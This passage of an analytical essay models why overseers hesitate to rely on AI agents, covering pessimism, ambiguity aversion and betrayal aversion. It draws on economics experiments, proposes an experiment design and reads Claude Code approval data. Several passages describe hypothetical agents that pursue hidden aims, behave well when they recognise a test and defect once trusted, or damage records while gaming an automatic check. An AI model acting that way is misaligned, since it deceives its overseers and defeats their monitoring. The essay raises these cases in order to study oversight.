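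Confidence in an AI's abilities can therefore make people optimistic about its forecasts but pessimistic about playing games with it. Similarly, an overseer might be sure that her agent can move the database but doubt that it will do what she intended. A study of forecasts would classify her as an optimist, even though the belief that matters here is the one about the agent's aims.

People also get more feedback on forecasts, because forecasts turn out right or wrong. Dvorak and colleagues gave no feedback between games, so participants never learned that ChatGPT always cooperated in two of them. They also used a version of ChatGPT from January 2023, when just over half of the participants had never used it. But prior use did not significantly reduce the effect, so unfamiliarity alone does not explain it.

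### Expecting cooperation and taking advantage of it

People can be less cooperative with machines even when they expect the machines to cooperate. In *Exploiting the machine*, a study from Universitat Jaume I in Spain, Barreda-Tarrazona, Jaramillo-Gutiérrez and colleagues (2025) recorded people's choices and expectations in a prisoner's dilemma. The partner was either a human or an artificial agent playing on a human's behalf. In single-round games, people cooperated equally often with both. In games with several rounds, they cooperated less with the artificial agent, and when they expected cooperation, they were more likely to exploit the agent than a human.

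Here a better opinion of the machine leads to less cooperation. An experimenter who recorded only the choices could easily mistake exploitation for distrust. The prisoner's dilemma results in the Konstanz study are open to the same doubt, because the study did not ask participants what they expected before each choice. The overseer's decision is more like a stag hunt. If her agent would do what she intends, she gets 15 by relying on it and only 10 by checking, so she gains nothing by refusing a cooperative agent. A tendency to exploit machines therefore cannot explain her reluctance to rely on it.

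Not everyone exploits machines. Karpus, Shirai and colleagues found in *Human cooperation with artificial agents varies across countries* that Americans cooperated significantly less with artificial agents than with humans in two classic games, while Japanese participants cooperated equally with both. In *Bounded Normative Equivalence in Human-AI Cooperation*, participants playing the prisoner's dilemma both expected their partner to cooperate and cooperated themselves in nearly half of all cases, and slightly more often when the partner was labelled "AI". They exploited their partner, defecting while expecting cooperation, in only about 10% to 20% of cases.

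In the most recent experiment, people were generous to an AI. In *Playing Against the Machine* (2026), Anwar and Georgalos had 234 participants play repeated prisoner's dilemmas, most of them against GPT-5.2, a far newer OpenAI model than the one in the Konstanz study. Without communication, they cooperated 49% of the time. A chat before the first round raised this to 84%, and chatting before every round added less than one percentage point. When they could chat before every round, participants tended to cooperate with a human partner only as long as the partner did, but to cooperate with the AI whatever it did.

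GPT-5.2 usually began by cooperating and rarely defected first, so participants had good reason to expect cooperation and many chances to exploit it, but most did not exploit it. The effect of a single chat suggests that beliefs about an AI partner can change quickly, although chatting may also have made people feel bound by their own promises, which they mostly kept. The effect does not show that people's beliefs became more accurate in general, since an AI agent with a different aim could presumably make reassuring promises too.

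### Algorithm aversion: low expectations or dislike

Psychologists and economists have also studied a broader reluctance to rely on algorithms, called algorithm aversion. Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey popularised the term in 2015, after finding that people abandon an algorithm after seeing it make mistakes, even if it still outperforms human forecasters. According to the survey in Antoniou's *Understanding the Source of Algorithmic Aversion* (2025), later studies have found weaker effects, no effect, or a preference for algorithms. People tend to trust algorithms less for tasks that seem to need judgement or intuition, such as recommending jokes, than for tasks with a measurable result.

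Antoniou adapts an economic model of discrimination to separate two possible causes. An evaluator may expect less of algorithms on average, or she may dislike choosing an algorithm however well it performs. She sees a piece of work, knows whether a human or an algorithm produced it, and combines her prior expectation with what she can tell about its quality. The model measures her aversion, at a given level of apparent quality, as

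[*τq* / (*τq* + *τη*)] · (*μH* − *μA*) + (*cA* − *cH*).

Here *μH* and *μA* are the average quality she expects from humans and algorithms, and *cH* and *cA* are her dislike of relying on each. The precision *τq* measures how certain her prior expectation is, and *τη* measures how clear the evidence is. The fraction in front is the weight of her prior expectation. It falls towards zero as the evidence becomes clearer, so her prejudice about quality has less influence, while her dislike does not depend on the evidence.

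Suppose she expects human work to score 60 out of 100 and an algorithm's work to score 50, and her dislike of algorithms counts against the algorithm by another 5 points. With no evidence about the work in front of her, the algorithm has a 15-point disadvantage. The disadvantage falls to 10 points if the evidence is as precise as her prior expectation, 6 points if it is nine times as precise, and 5 points if it is perfect. An experimenter can therefore make the evidence more precise and measure how much of the aversion remains.

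Antoniou ran an experiment with 349 people in the United Kingdom, who judged whether five answers to economics questions were correct and earned £0.50 for each correct judgement. Some read that economists had written the answers, some read that AI chatbots had written the same answers, and some read nothing about the source. One version of the test used questions with clear mathematical answers. The other used questions that called for judgement, where people would have to rely more on their prior expectations.

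People did not rate the economists' answers significantly higher in either version, so Antoniou found no aversion to explain. Low expectations and dislike may both have been absent, or one could have offset the other, though she found no sign of that. For the mathematical questions, her test ruled out a difference of 1.5 votes on a scale from −5 to 5, but a modest effect is still possible.

The null result is better evidence about beliefs than about attitudes. A participant earned the same £0.50 for correctly rejecting a chatbot's answer as for correctly accepting it. Accepting and rejecting were therefore bets on the same answer, and she should choose the one she thinks is more likely to win, whether or not she dislikes ambiguity. Disliking algorithms would also give her little reason to reject a correct answer, because she would lose money by doing so and didn't have to depend on the chatbot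 for anything else.

Other work suggests that some distrust can remain after people learn that an algorithm performs well. Antoniou cites a 2024 experiment in which Ivanova-Stenzel and Tolksdorf told participants how well an algorithm performed. Participants then relied on it more, but still less than they should have. In Antoniou's model, the part of the under-reliance that disappeared reflects low expectations. The rest could reflect dislike, or it could reflect insensitivity, since insensitive people would also respond too weakly to good news.

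### The same record from a human, an AI and a die

A good record should reduce pessimism about an AI, if people learn from it. Herold, Lambrecht and Wengström (2025), in *Hot Hands or Cold Bots?*, tested whether people learn as much from an AI's successes and failures as from a human's. They recruited 900 participants online and excluded the fastest and slowest, which left 810. Each participant saw 24 sequences of eight outcomes, each a success or a failure, and decided whether to count on the next attempt succeeding. One group read that the outcomes came from an AI model predicting share prices, another that they came from a person doing the same, and a third that they came from rolls of a die, where a roll counted as a success if it beat a fixed but unknown number. All three groups saw the same sequences.

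A participant could win £0.75 for a correct answer, whether she had counted on success or on failure. Her choice therefore depended on which she thought more likely. Attitudes to ambiguity cancelled out, as they did for Antoniou's participants, so the experiment measured beliefs.

Participants counted on the next attempt about equally often in the human, AI and die groups, with a median of 12 times out of 24, so they were not pessimistic about the AI in general. Herold and colleagues compared mostly successful sequences with the same sequences after swapping successes and failures. A mostly successful record raised the share of participants who counted on success by 61 percentage points for the human, 56 for the AI and 30 for the die. The difference between the human and the AI was significant in a regression that used every answer, but not in a comparison that used one average per participant.

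Even if the difference is real, people reacted to the AI's record about 92% as strongly as to the human's. The much weaker reaction to the die is odd, because a die's record is clearly informative. If every threshold from one to six was equally likely at the start, six successes in eight rolls imply about a 70% chance that the next roll will succeed. Eight share-price predictions provide very little evidence of anyone's skill. People seem to look for ability in a person's or an AI's record, but treat a die's as luck. After a run of successes, they also expected a reversal more from the die than from the AI or the human.

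In a second stage, participants learned how many of their own answers had been right and chose between an AI and a human for one more sequence. About four in five of those who had seen only dice picked the AI, which matches the optimism about machine forecasts in the INSEAD article. Among those who had been judging an AI, 65% stayed with it after good results and 47% after bad ones. Algorithm aversion in its original sense predicts that bad results drive people away from an AI more than from a human, but the difference here was not significant. Participants may not have blamed the forecaster, though, because the results measured how well they themselves had guessed.

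A record of share-price predictions measures competence. If people judged an agent's aims from its record in the same way, they would draw strong conclusions from eight jobs done well, and an agent that recognised tests could exploit this by behaving well during them.

### How far evidence can change a refusal

The three explanations imply different reactions to good news about an agent. Take the job in which a bad result is worth 0 and an overseer will rely on the agent only if she gives the good result a weight of at least 0.67. Three overseers initially refuse. The first is neutral about ambiguity but puts the probability that the agent will do what she intends at 0.20. The second puts it at 0.50 but is ambiguity averse (*a* = 0, *b* = 0.30). The third also puts it at 0.50 but has the attitudes of the median member of the Dutch panel (*a* = 0.60, *b* = 0.06). Each then sees evidence that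 is 20 times as likely to come from an agent that does what she intends as from one that does not.

| Overseer | Belief before | Belief after | Weight before | Weight after | Relies on it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pessimistic | 0.20 | 0.83 | 0.20 | 0.83 | Yes |
| Ambiguity averse | 0.50 | 0.95 | 0.35 | 0.80 | Yes |
| Insensitive | 0.50 | 0.95 | 0.47 | 0.65 | No |

The pessimist now relies on the agent, as she should if her low estimate was her only reason to refuse. The averse overseer also relies on it, but she still gives the good result 15 points less weight than she believes it deserves, and she would still refuse a job in which failure would be a disaster. A longer record might reduce this penalty by making the odds less ambiguous, but it would not reduce a dislike of relying on machines as such. The insensitive overseer ends up more optimistic about the agent than the pessimist,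 yet she is the only one of the three who still refuses.

These calculations assume that people get to see the evidence. *Is Your Machine Better Than You?* studies whether a decision maker who supervises a machine in high-stakes decisions, such as whether to perform a biopsy, can ever learn if its recommendations are better than hers. If she overrules the machine and cancels a biopsy, nobody learns what the biopsy would have found. According to ESMT Berlin's summary of this research, *Machines can make better decisions than humans*, overruling the machine biases what people learn about it, and people can keep doing so without any deep mistrust of machines. A pessimist can therefore stay pessimistic for years, and her refusals will look as fixed as if they came from an aversion.

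## What each account predicts for overseers, and how to tell them apart

Suppose an overseer lets an AI agent move her firm's records only if agents like it have done what people intended in at least 53% of comparable jobs. Relying on the agent is worth 15 to her if it does what she intended and 8 if it doesn't, while checking is worth 10. A neutral person with these payoffs would set the cutoff at 29%. At least three kinds of overseer would set it at 53%.

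One overseer believes the record but dislikes unknown odds. Her source function is *w*(*p*) = *p*², so relying on the agent is worth 8 + 7*p*² to her, which reaches 10 when *p* is √(2/7), or 0.53. Another also believes the record and doesn't mind unknown odds, but a betrayal would hurt her as much as losing a further 3.74. Her threshold is (2 + 3.74)/(7 + 3.74), which is also 0.53. A third thinks agents behave only about half as well as their records suggest. She multiplies every recorded rate by 0.53, so she needs a record of 53% before her own estimate reaches 2/7.

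All three rely on the same agents and check the same agents, so an experimenter cannot tell them apart by collecting more decisions at these payoffs and has to change something else.

### Changing one thing at a time

Multiplying the payoffs by ten, to 150, 100 and 80, leaves the neutral threshold at 2/7. The ambiguity-averse overseer and the pessimist also keep their threshold of 0.53, because it depends only on the ratio of possible loss to possible gain. For the betrayal-averse overseer, the added loss from betrayal stays at 3.74, which is now small relative to the payoffs, so her threshold falls to (20 + 3.74)/(70 + 3.74), or 0.32. If the payoffs are instead a tenth of the original, her threshold rises to 0.89, so she would be strictest about the jobs with the least at stake.

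This calculation assumes that utility is linear, although square-root or logarithmic utility would also keep the ambiguity-averse overseer's threshold the same at both stakes. It also assumes that the hurt of betrayal does not grow with the loss. If a tenfold loss hurts ten times as much, the betrayal-averse overseer's threshold stays at 0.53 too. A constant threshold would therefore do little to distinguish the accounts, while a fall to 0.32 would count against ambiguity aversion and pessimism. A fall would not establish betrayal aversion, though, because an overseer who loses a fixed 1.74 in utility from giving up control, whatever the result, would have almost the same thresholds, 0.53 at the original stakes and 0.31 at the higher ones.

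The experimenter can instead tell the overseer the odds, as Fetchenhauer and Dunning did with human trustees. Suppose 100 agents have each finished a job, 40 of them as intended, and the overseer is assigned one agent at random. The ambiguity-averse overseer gave the good result a weight of only 0.16 when she had to guess at this 40%. Provided she takes known odds at face value, she now gives it 0.40 and relies on the agent. The pessimist also relies on it if she believes the figure. The betrayal-averse overseer still requires a 53% chance of a good result, so she checks.

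Changing the cause of the loss is a less conclusive test. If a random fault spoils the records, nobody has betrayed the overseer, and a betrayal-averse person's threshold drops to 0.29. Someone who dislikes all unknown odds should keep a threshold of 0.53 if the odds of a fault are equally unknown. But someone who dislikes unknown odds only when they concern an agent's aims would also lower their threshold, because the uncertainty is now about a fault. The comparison therefore identifies betrayal aversion only if people know the odds.

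Hiding the cause of a loss avoids this problem, since the source and the odds stay the same. There must be more than one possible cause, or the overseer could infer it from the loss. Suppose that 40 of the 100 agents do what was intended, random faults ruin 30 jobs, and 30 agents pursue another aim. If the overseer will learn why she lost, half of the possible losses carry the extra hurt of betrayal. Her threshold is then (2 + 1.87)/(7 + 1.87), or 0.44, which is above the 0.40 chance of success, so she checks. If she will learn only that the result is worth 8, her threshold falls to 0.29 if what hurts is learning of the betrayal, but stays at 0.44 if she minds being betrayed even without knowing it. Aimone and Houser's experiments with human partners could not separate the dread of learning of a betrayal from the dread of being betrayed, but this design could.

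### An experiment that combines the tests

A full experiment would have six groups, one for each combination of three causes of loss with known or unknown odds. In the chance groups, an ordinary script moves the records and a random fault may spoil them. In the incompetence groups, an AI agent tries to do what the overseer intended but may lack the skill. In the own-aim groups, a capable agent may pursue a different result from the one the overseer intended.

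These causes correspond roughly to Butler and Miller's breakdown of intention, in which someone fully intends an outcome only if he acts voluntarily, foresees the outcome and desires it. The script meets none of these criteria. The incompetent agent acts, but it neither foresees nor aims at the loss. The capable agent comes closest to meeting all three, although damage to the records may be a side effect of pursuing its goal.

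The incompetent agent has to share the overseer's aim, because participants might welcome incompetence in an agent they thought was working against them. In an earlier version of their study, Butler and Miller reported that, compared with relying on chance, people demanded better odds from a competent partner with opposed interests but accepted worse odds if such a partner was incompetent.

The capable agents must really pursue another aim, because the results would be hard to interpret if participants doubted the description. If the experimenters instruct an agent to cheat, participants may blame the experimenters. Jobs in which agents departed from the task without being told to would be better, but the experimenters would need to collect many of them and work out what each agent was doing.

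Each participant should know about only one version, to avoid anchoring. The experimenters should also assign people to versions at random within each session. Butler and Miller did so because students from different degree programmes tended to turn up at different times.

Each participant would state the six matching probabilities that Li and colleagues use to compute the indices for ambiguity aversion (*b*) and insensitivity (*a*). Whether they did this before or after deciding would be randomized. The three events could be that the job succeeds, that the older records are damaged, or that the newer records are damaged. Both kinds of damage would leave the overseer with 8, so splitting damage into two events would not change the decision. The six answers also give an estimate of her beliefs.

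The experimenters would then observe whether she checks the agent's work. *Disentangling trust from cooperation* (Perret, Han and colleagues, 2025) defines trust as reduced monitoring. Experimenters can measure monitoring without access to anyone's inner states and, unlike the amount sent in a trust game, it does not also reflect generosity. Monitoring does depend on the time, effort or money that checking takes, so these must be the same in every group.

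The table shows what each type of overseer should do with payoffs of 15, 10 and 8. The true rate is 40% throughout, and everyone except the pessimist guesses it correctly when nobody states it.

| Reason for reluctance | Own aim, odds unknown | Own aim, 40% stated | Incompetence, 40% stated | Chance, 40% stated | Other measurements |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ambiguity aversion | Checks | Relies | Relies | Relies | High *b* |
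| Pessimism | Checks | Relies | Relies | Relies | Low belief, *b* near 0 |
| Betrayal aversion | Checks | Checks | Relies | Relies | Accurate belief |
| Dislike of depending on an AI | Checks | Checks | Checks | Relies | Accurate belief |

Betrayal aversion predicts that people will check a capable agent with another aim but rely on an incompetent one, even though they know both succeed 40% of the time. If they check both, they probably dislike depending on AI in general. Ambiguity aversion and pessimism predict the same decisions, so the experimenters need the matching probabilities to distinguish them. The groups with unknown odds for chance and incompetence would show whether ambiguity aversion or pessimism applies only to agents' aims.

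Testing for insensitivity requires different payoffs, because with the payoffs above it makes people more willing to rely on a doubtful agent. Suppose the bad result is worth 0 and 80% of agents behave. A neutral overseer relies on the agent because she requires only 67%. An overseer with the median Dutch attitudes to stock-market ambiguity gives an unknown 80% chance a weight of only 59%, so she checks, but she relies on the agent once she knows the odds. A betrayal cost of 3.74 raises the threshold only to 73%, so a betrayal-averse overseer relies on the agent whether or not she knows the odds.

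Such an experiment would need about 90 people per group, or roughly 550 in all, to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in checking from 50% to 30%. Testing higher stakes and hidden causes would require more groups. The experimenters should also recruit some people who supervise AI agents at work, since students may treat the agent as a novelty.

### What approval records can show

The most detailed records from real work come from Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, and they show more reliance than reluctance. Its *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) covers Claude Code, an agent that programmers use to write and run software. People with fewer than 50 sessions let it act without any approval in about 20% of sessions, and people with 750 sessions did so in more than 40%. Experienced users also interrupted it more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new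 users. Anthropic suggests that experienced users had switched from approving every step to watching for trouble.

All of the accounts can explain why people use automatic approval more as they gain experience. Good results may have made users more optimistic, or familiarity may have made the odds less ambiguous. People who felt betrayed may have stopped using the product and so dropped out of the data. Anthropic also mentions that Claude Code asked for approval by default, so some users may just have taken time to change the setting.

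Anthropic estimates that a human is involved in some way in 73% of the actions taken by agents that other companies build on Claude. The figure is 87% for the simplest tasks and 67% for the most complex. An overseer worried about unknown odds might watch complex work more closely, but approving each step becomes impractical when a task has many steps. The estimates rely on Claude's own classifications, and Anthropic cannot see whether a customer's staff review the work later.

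Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (August 2026) reported that users approved 97% of permission requests and began a quarter of interactive sessions with permission checks switched off, but rejected 39% of the agent's plans. A general distrust of AI can hardly explain why people reject so many plans and so few permission requests from the same product. They may read plans more carefully, or reject them because they want the work done differently.

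Anthropic also commissioned a test with 1,053 paid professional testers that replaced one permission request with a plainly dangerous command. 13.6% of the testers refused it. The refusal rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more requests. The testers weren't working on their own projects and had little to lose, and Anthropic published the figures to support a change that lets an automated check replace most approvals. But the fall within sessions suggests that many people stop reading the requests.

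A person who approves commands without reading them has not compared any odds with a threshold. Her approvals hardly vary with danger, so she looks like an insensitive overseer, even though she might easily tell a dangerous command from a safe one if she looked. For the same reason, a 97% approval rate is only weak evidence against betrayal aversion. A large fixed hurt from betrayal should make people strict about small, routine actions, but only if they treat each one as a decision to trust.

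The records also leave out the most reluctant overseers, who never adopt an agent. They don't show what overseers believed, the odds of failure, or how much harm a failure would do. A developer could learn more by asking all its users what failure rate they expect for each type of action, then showing a random half of them the measured rates. If people who guessed correctly become more willing to approve after seeing the rate, they were probably reacting to ambiguity.

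### Audits, failure rates, guarantees and explanations

An audit that finds what the overseer expected should change her decision only if she is ambiguity averse. An ambiguity-averse overseer who thought the agent 40% likely to behave will stop checking and rely on it once a reliable audit confirms that figure. A pessimist who expected 21% keeps checking if the audit finds 21%, and a betrayal-averse overseer keeps checking even if it confirms her estimate of 40%. The pessimist would rely on the agent only if the audit found better odds than she expected, and the betrayal-averse overseer only if the odds met her stricter threshold. Real audits only narrow the range of possible odds, and they narrow it less if the agent can recognise a test.

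Published failure rates work like audits if they cover comparable jobs and include the number of jobs that went well. For a betrayal-averse overseer, the share of failures that came from an agent's own aim, *s*, also matters, because her threshold is (2 + *sc*)/(7 + *sc*). With *c* at 3.74, the threshold is 0.53 when every failure is a betrayal, 0.44 when half are, and 0.32 when one in ten is. Separating ordinary faults from misconduct could therefore make her more willing to rely on an agent whose total failure rate has not changed, or less willing if she had assumed that most failures were accidents. Developers would have to classify failures honestly, which is difficult when an agent that hides its aim looks incompetent.

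A guarantee reduces the overseer's financial loss but not the hurt of betrayal. The table shows the success rate she requires before relying on the AI if the developer compensates her for half or all of the 2 points she loses when relying turns out worse than checking.

| Overseer | No guarantee | Half of the loss | All of the loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral | 0.29 | 0.17 | 0 |
| Ambiguity averse | 0.53 | 0.41 | 0 |
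| Pessimistic | 0.53 | 0.31 | 0 |
| Betrayal averse | 0.53 | 0.49 | 0.43 |

With a full guarantee, relying on the agent can't leave an overseer with less money than checking, so neither ambiguity nor pessimism gives her a reason to refuse. Only a betrayal-averse overseer would still turn down an agent that succeeds 40% of the time.

Experiments between people suggest that compensation increases trust more in some places than in others. *The Elasticity of Trust* (Bohnet, Herrmann and colleagues, 2012) compared ways of promoting trust in the United States and the Arab Middle East. Its conclusion, as quoted in Marginal Revolution's *The elasticity of trust in the Middle East* (2011), was that reducing the cost of betrayal increased trust in the United States but not in Jordan. In Saudi Arabia, people trusted more when they could pay to take revenge on a partner who betrayed them. A related paper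 by Bohnet, Herrmann and Zeckhauser, also called *The Elasticity of Trust*, found that trust responded less to the likelihood and cost of betrayal in Kuwait, Oman and the United Arab Emirates than in Switzerland and the United States, partly because of betrayal aversion.

The table fits this pattern, since halving the loss lowers the betrayal-averse threshold by only 4 or 5 points, compared with 12 for a neutral person. If the results carry over to AI, a developer's promise to pay damages may do little to reassure the overseers who most fear betrayal. They might care more about penalties that make misconduct less likely. Overseers can hardly take revenge on an AI agent, so those penalties would have to fall on the developer.

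Explanations of misconduct could affect all three sources of reluctance. If a developer shows that an agent misbehaves mainly when it has an impossible task, an overseer can keep such tasks away from it. The explanation reduces ambiguity and may make her more optimistic about her other jobs. It may also reduce the feeling of betrayal, by making the misconduct look like the result of a badly designed task. But Butler and Miller note that people tend to regard the harmful side effects of selfish actions as intentional. An overseer may therefore still feel betrayed if she learns that an agent ruined her records only because it was trying to pass an automatic check.

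A developer could also spare an overseer the hurt of betrayal by not telling her why an agent failed. *Harnessing the Benefits of Betrayal Aversion*, a later experiment by Aimone and Houser, notes that many successful institutions let people avoid painful information. With AI agents, though, the cause of one failure is evidence about the next. An overseer who never learns that an agent pursued another aim may give it a job in which the same aim does far more damage. A firm could have a separate team investigate causes and give her only the updated odds, so that she could use the evidence without hearing the painful details. If the firm withheld the evidence too, she would become more willing to rely on an agent that was no safer.

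### Is the reluctance a mistake?

Pessimism is a mistake if the belief behind it is wrong, and better evidence can correct it. Ambiguity aversion is harder to judge because two people with the same evidence can disagree about how to act on it.

Li and colleagues point out that many researchers consider ambiguity aversion rational, and cite a 1989 paper by Itzhak Gilboa and David Schmeidler. In Gilboa and Schmeidler's model, a person whose evidence does not support a single probability considers a set of them and judges each option by its lowest expected utility across the set. If the overseer knows only that her agent is between 15% and 65% likely to behave, relying is worth at least 8 + 7 × 0.15, or 9.05. Checking is worth 10, so she checks.

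Following this rule differs from believing that the chance of good conduct is 15%. A pessimist who believed that would bet on misconduct at even odds. An overseer who follows the rule would turn down that bet too, because the chance of misconduct could be as low as 35%. She insists on options that do reasonably well whichever probability is right. The rule is attractive when she must justify her decision to others and has no good argument for any particular number. Handing over more jobs does not remove the problem. Over a hundred jobs, good and bad luck tend to cancel out, but if the agent's true rate of good conduct is 15%, she loses on nearly every batch.

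Critics reply that the rule can lead a person to accept a sure loss. Suppose the overseer owns one ticket that pays 1 if the agent behaves and another that pays 1 if it does not. Together the tickets are certain to pay 1, but she values them separately at 0.15 and 0.35. If the offers came one at a time, she would sell both for a little over 0.50. She avoids this loss if she considers the tickets together. Li and colleagues note that some theorists accept this answer and argue that a rational person need not judge each decision in isolation. But considering decisions together is demanding for someone who approves an agent's actions all day.

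The more practical objection is that an overseer who always refuses never learns how often the agent behaves. If it behaves 15% of the time, she would lose 9.5 on average by trying it on ten jobs. If it behaves 65% of the time, she gains an average of 2.55 per job, so four more jobs would make up a loss of 9.5. A trial is therefore worthwhile for anyone with a long series of similar, low-stakes jobs, even if she weights the worst case heavily.

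The trial is less informative if the agent behaves well only until she trusts it. Perret and colleagues model such a strategy, which cooperates until its partner has seen enough good behaviour to relax, then defects. If the overseer checks one job in ten at random from then on, such an agent does ten jobs on average before she catches it. She can tolerate that at 2 points a job, but not if one bad job would destroy the firm. The case for caution is therefore strongest where a failure would be catastrophic and an agent could be waiting for a chance to defect. Insensitivity is harder to defend in either situation, because it makes her ignore differences in likelihood that she recognises.

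Betrayal aversion is easy to defend when the overseer bears all the consequences herself. At 40% odds, relying on the agent is worth 10.8 in money, 0.8 more than checking, but the expected hurt is 0.6 × 3.74, or about 2.2, so she is better off checking. If the money belongs to her firm, her refusal to rely on the agent costs the firm 0.8 per job to protect her feelings. The firm may accept that as part of treating its staff well, or it could assign the decision to someone who would mind betrayal less. If the consequences fall on patients or customers who would be safer with the agent, her dread of betrayal is a poor reason to leave them at greater risk.

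Koehler and Gershoff (2005) argue that avoiding betrayal can be reasonable even when the betrayer is a safety product with no intentions. An air bag that kills a driver may make other people distrust car makers and safety agencies and feel less secure. An overseer can weigh such effects on others. She can also weigh the chance that an agent that once pursued its own aim will do so again, and the possibility that refusing such agents will push developers to build better ones. She can estimate all these consequences and explain them to the people she decides for.

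Her own dread is different, because it would be just as strong without those consequences. If her customers would also feel betrayed by the agent, she should give weight to their feelings, but she would have to find out how they feel. Customers who have never dealt with the agent may care only whether their records are intact.
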